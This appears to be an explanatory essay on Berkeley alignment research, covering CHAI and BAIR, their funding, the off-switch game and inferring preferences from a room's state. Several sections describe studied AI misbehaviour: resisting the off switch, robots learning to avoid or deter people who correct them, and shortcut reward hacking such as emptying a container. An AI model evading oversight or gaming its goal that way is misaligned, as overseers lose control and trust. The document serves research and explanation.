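Alignment research is "inside BAIR" mainly in the sense that CHAI and BAIR share people. Rohin Shah, for example, could belong to both, as could his advisers. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019) calls him a "CHAI grad student" and announces an article he had written for the BAIR Blog. The record of his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, lists Dragan and Russell as his advisers.

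CHAI and BAIR may also share a building again. CHAI, which has close ties to BAIR, now lists the Gateway as its address.

### The ideas CHAI started with

CHAI's founders started from the problem that people can't write down everything they want. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell described a game between a person and a robot. Both score points when the person's preferences are satisfied, but only the person knows those preferences, so the robot has to learn them from what the person does.

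The same four researchers then asked when a robot would let someone switch it off. Let $U$ be the value to the person of an action the robot is considering. If the robot acts, the expected value is $E[U]$, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for a person who allows the action only when $U$ is positive, the expected value is $E[\max(U, 0)]$, which is never lower than either alternative.

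Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while waiting for the person is worth 6. The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to accept the off switch. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and the argument is weaker if the person often makes mistakes.

### Who paid for the work

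Open Philanthropy has paid for much of Berkeley's alignment research. It had changed its name to Coefficient Giving by December 2025, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). The table lists its larger dated grants, with figures from its own announcements and those of Good Ventures, a foundation that gives money on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

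| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | CHAI | $5,555,550 | Launching the center |
| October 2017 | Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan | $1,450,016 | Studying robots with badly specified goals |
| November 2018 | Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar | $1,145,000 | Using generative models to make AI more robust and easier to interpret |
| November 2019 | CHAI | $200,000 | Research by students and postdocs |
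| December 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt | $1,111,000 | Robustness, learning people's values and combining their preferences |
| January 2021 | CHAI | $11,955,246 | Renewing the launch grant |
| February 2025 | Dragan's InterACT Lab | $775,000 | AI agents that work with and around people |
| May 2025 | Steinhardt's group | $2,587,634 | Computing power |
| June 2025 | Emma Pierson | $499,597 | Studying how the most advanced models behave |

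These nine grants total $25,279,043. Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to the university, *uc berkeley*, includes at least four more. Dawn Song and David Wagner each received $330,000, and Aditi Raghunathan's research received $87,829, all for work on making AI systems harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. Another $739,866 went to a benchmark for software engineering. The thirteen grants total about $26.8 million, two-thirds of it for CHAI. This excludes small grants for workshops and courses and anything awarded after June 2025.

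The university formally received this money, but every grant was for CHAI or a particular professor's work rather than for BAIR as a body. Most of the earlier grants paid for people. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* describes support for students and postdocs, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* describes funding for Steinhardt's students. Abbeel and Tamar could pay summer undergraduates as well as doctoral students, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*.

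More money reached the same groups through outside organizations. Open Philanthropy gave $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, partly to hire machine learning researchers to work with CHAI. Open Philanthropy later gave it another $1,126,160, mainly for a computing cluster for CHAI. Hofvarpnir Studios received $1,443,540 in March 2022 to build a cluster for Steinhardt's group that CHAI could also use, according to Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*. BAIR had no visible part in this arrangement between the two Berkeley alignment groups.

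CHAI has depended heavily on Open Philanthropy. By June 2022 it had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy and about $900,000 from two smaller funders, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy's share was about 95 percent of that total, but somewhat lower if Russell's own grants are counted, which included about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. The 2021 renewal covered five years, so it should have ended around the start of 2026, and it is unclear what has replaced it.

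### What Levine and Dragan set out to study

Levine, who works on robot learning, and Dragan each planned to spend about a fifth of their time on their 2017 project, with help from four graduate students, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*. They wanted to see whether problems that alignment researchers had mostly described in theory would show up in real robots.

Levine and Dragan reasoned in *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety* that the number of ways a simple goal can go wrong grows, perhaps exponentially, as the robot's surroundings get more complex. A test in a very simple world could therefore miss most of the problems.

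They planned to start with tasks where a robot might take a bad shortcut. For example, a robot told to deliver a container of liquid might empty it first to make it easier to carry. Later, they would let robots learn continuously in more open settings, possibly around people, and look for unexpected problems.

They also wanted to study habits that a robot picks up from its own experience. In an earlier experiment by Levine, a robot learning to grasp objects came to choose rubber erasers overwhelmingly because it had found early on a good way to pick them up. A robot that chooses what to practice can keep collecting data about the things it already does well.

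Another set of experiments concerned human oversight. The researchers would step in during a task, to stop the robot or guide it by hand, and see whether it learned to avoid or deter them. They wanted to know how long this took, whether people could recognize it, and whether a trick that worked on one person also worked on others. They would also watch what untrained users said and did, including their gestures, when they wanted to correct a robot, and use this to design better controls.

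It is unclear how many of these experiments took place. The funding allowed Levine and Dragan to change their focus, so the proposal is better evidence of what they thought was important in 2017 than of what they found.

### Learning what people want from a room

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) took up a related problem: a robot, like the waiter on the BAIR Blog, ignores whatever its reward leaves out. If Alice tells a robot only to reach a purple door, it may break a vase on the way. She could add a penalty for broken vases, but she would also have to think of every other such rule.

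The researchers' idea was that a room people live in already contains some of this information. If the vase is still intact after Alice has walked around it for months, she probably cares about it. The robot can therefore ask which preferences would make the room it sees most likely:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

Here $s_0$ is the state of the room when the robot starts, and $\theta$ is a list of numbers for how much Alice values each feature of the room, such as intact vases. A "past" is a full sequence of actions Alice might have taken and their effects. To get its probability, the robot multiplies the chance of Alice choosing each action by the chance of each effect. It then adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have left the room in state $s_0$, and looks for the $\theta$ that gives the highest total.

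The calculation needs a model of how Alice chooses, so the researchers assumed that the probability of her taking an action is proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ measures the reward she can expect from it. She therefore chooses almost at random when her options are about equally good, and nearly always takes the best one when it is much better.

An example with invented numbers shows how the sum works. Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and each time she could pass to the left of the vase, pass to the right, or walk through it. If she doesn't care about the vase, she chooses each route a third of the time. There are 1,024 combinations of left and right that leave the vase intact, and their probabilities add up to only about 0.017. If she does care, she might walk through it just 2 percent of the time, and the probabilities of those combinations add up to about 0.82. An intact vase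 is then about 47 times as likely if she cares about it. After a single crossing it would be only about 1.5 times as likely, because she would have had only one chance to break it.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated grid worlds, adding the preferences it inferred to the robot's incomplete instructions. They compared it with simpler rules that penalize change. In one test, a robot trying to keep everything unchanged broke a toy train to stop it from moving around its track. A robot using the new method left the train alone, because the train's position gave no information about what Alice wanted. In another test, a robot with no instructions saw apples in a basket and correctly inferred that it should pick more.

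The method also failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. Its survival there was no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot broke it, whereas the simpler rules protected it. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, the BAIR Blog version of the work, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) noted that bad habits also create a conflict, because a robot that learns from a messy room won't conclude that Alice wants it clean, even if she has asked for that.

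A more basic limit was that the robot had to know exactly how its world worked and which features mattered. Two years later, Lindner, Shah and colleagues relaxed this requirement in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021). They trained neural networks to pick out useful features and to infer what probably came before a given state. Their system could learn to reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of a simulated robot performing it.

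The two papers show how loosely these organizations are connected. Shah, Abbeel and Dragan were at Berkeley, and their coauthors on the 2019 paper, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov of the University of Amsterdam and Jordan Alexander of Stanford, also did the work there. The 2019 paper lists the three Berkeley researchers under the university, while the 2021 paper lists them under CHAI. The code for the first paper is in CHAI's GitHub account, and the explanation for general readers is on BAIR's blog.

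The vase problem now looks dated in one respect, because large language models have learned from text that people don't like broken vases and have less need to infer this from how a room is arranged. Getting a system to act on what it has learned about people's wishes is still an open problem.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Berkeley's newer alignment work is more about language models than about robots in small simulated worlds. Steinhardt's group, which Open Philanthropy describes as specializing in aligning machine learning systems, is one of the main examples. Its largest recent grant covers three years of computing for Steinhardt, his students and other researchers connected with Berkeley, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. The grant is more than twice what Steinhardt received in 2019 to pay students, which suggests that experimenting on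 large models has become expensive.

Pierson's project, described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior*, studies the behavior of advanced AI models by building on a method for finding patterns in large amounts of text. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks each text down into a small number of features. Pierson earlier looked for features of restaurant reviews that predicted how many stars a customer gave. A language model then described each feature in plain words so that people could check whether the pattern was real. It isn't clear whether Pierson's group belongs to BAIR.

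Among BAIR's 2026 graduates, Lauffer's work on risks from interacting AI agents and Luo's on interpreting generative models are part of the same general shift. It is too early to judge most of the new grants by their results.

### The case for an academic home

Open Philanthropy wanted CHAI to help build a research field. In 2016 it expected a center to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps choose it as a career, and to give people already in the field more time to work on it. It also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would establish AI safety as a normal part of machine learning. Russell was a large part of CHAI's appeal, because Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI.

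The funder published a forecast with the grant, estimating a 50 percent chance that two years later CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation.

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the outcome. The spending condition was probably the harder one to meet. The launch grant averaged only $1.1 million a year, so CHAI would have needed roughly $900,000 a year from elsewhere, or would have had to spend the grant faster than planned. The renewal described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* averages about $2.4 million a year, so CHAI probably passed $2 million a year at some point, though not necessarily by August 2018. The renewal is still well below the roughly $7 million a year that Russell thought a fully funded center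 could eventually spend.

The evidence on reputation is better. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors, credits CHAI's professors with a "very strong reputation in the field" and argues that the center gives a controversial subject academic legitimacy. Founders Pledge was working with Open Philanthropy as its research partner, so its opinion isn't fully independent. The funder also renewed its support at more than twice the original amount, which suggests that it was satisfied.

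The hope of attracting recruits also seems to have been at least partly fulfilled. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT and later received one of a group of alignment grants from Open Philanthropy, as did Dan Klein at Berkeley. According to *Anca Dragan*, a biography on the conference-talk site Underline, Dragan's former students have become professors at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, though not all of them work on alignment. Some of these people would probably have entered the field without CHAI.

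### Objections to housing safety research at BAIR

Alignment is a small part of what BAIR does. One page of its blog from early 2019 has nine research posts, and only Shah's is about alignment. The others cover subjects such as robots' sense of touch, gene expression and microscopes. In the 2026 class, one graduate in 37 listed AI safety as a main focus. One could argue that a few alignment groups make a lab look more responsible while most of its work makes AI more capable.

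The two kinds of research are also hard to separate within a single group. Levine and Dragan expected to build robots with "substantially more complex capabilities" in the first year of their safety project. Abbeel, who received safety funding in 2018, now leads Amazon's work on large language models.

Levine and Dragan would presumably reply that they needed capable robots because some failures don't appear in simple ones. This is a good reason for alignment researchers to work near people who build such systems. Moving them out of BAIR would also do little to slow the other groups, since each has its own grants. But neither point shows that a project like Levine and Dragan's makes AI safer overall. That depends on whether its safety findings matter more than the capabilities it adds, and nobody seems to have measured this.

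A second worry is that companies hire away the people a university has trained. Dragan is on leave from Berkeley to head AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and according to her biography on Underline, she formerly served on BAIR's steering committee. Shah also works at DeepMind. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) described their team there as focusing more than before on getting safety work into production. The DeepMind Institute, the company's essay outlet, has published a piece by Shah and Dragan on why people should remain able to read an AI system's written reasoning.

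Whether the departures count as a loss depends on what the funding was for. If the aim was to have more people working on AI safety, Dragan and Shah still do that work, now at a company that builds some of the most advanced models. In *What to optimize for*, a July 2025 conference talk, Dragan described her career as one long interest in what goals systems should have, from robot arms to Google's Gemini models. The departures are more of a loss if the aim was to give the subject a lasting place in universities, because students have less time with a senior adviser and outsiders have fewer independent experts to consult.

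Dragan still has ties to Berkeley. She was one of CHAI's lead researchers when she wrote the biography, and Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* names her as head of the lab that received the February 2025 gift. She could return from her leave of absence, but there is no public date for her return.

The need for computing power probably makes it harder for Berkeley to keep such people. The three computer grants for Steinhardt's group and CHAI total about $5.2 million, more than the combined funding in the table for Levine, Dragan, Abbeel and Tamar. Researchers at Google DeepMind can study Gemini from inside the company that trains it, while a Berkeley group has to find a donor before it can run large experiments.
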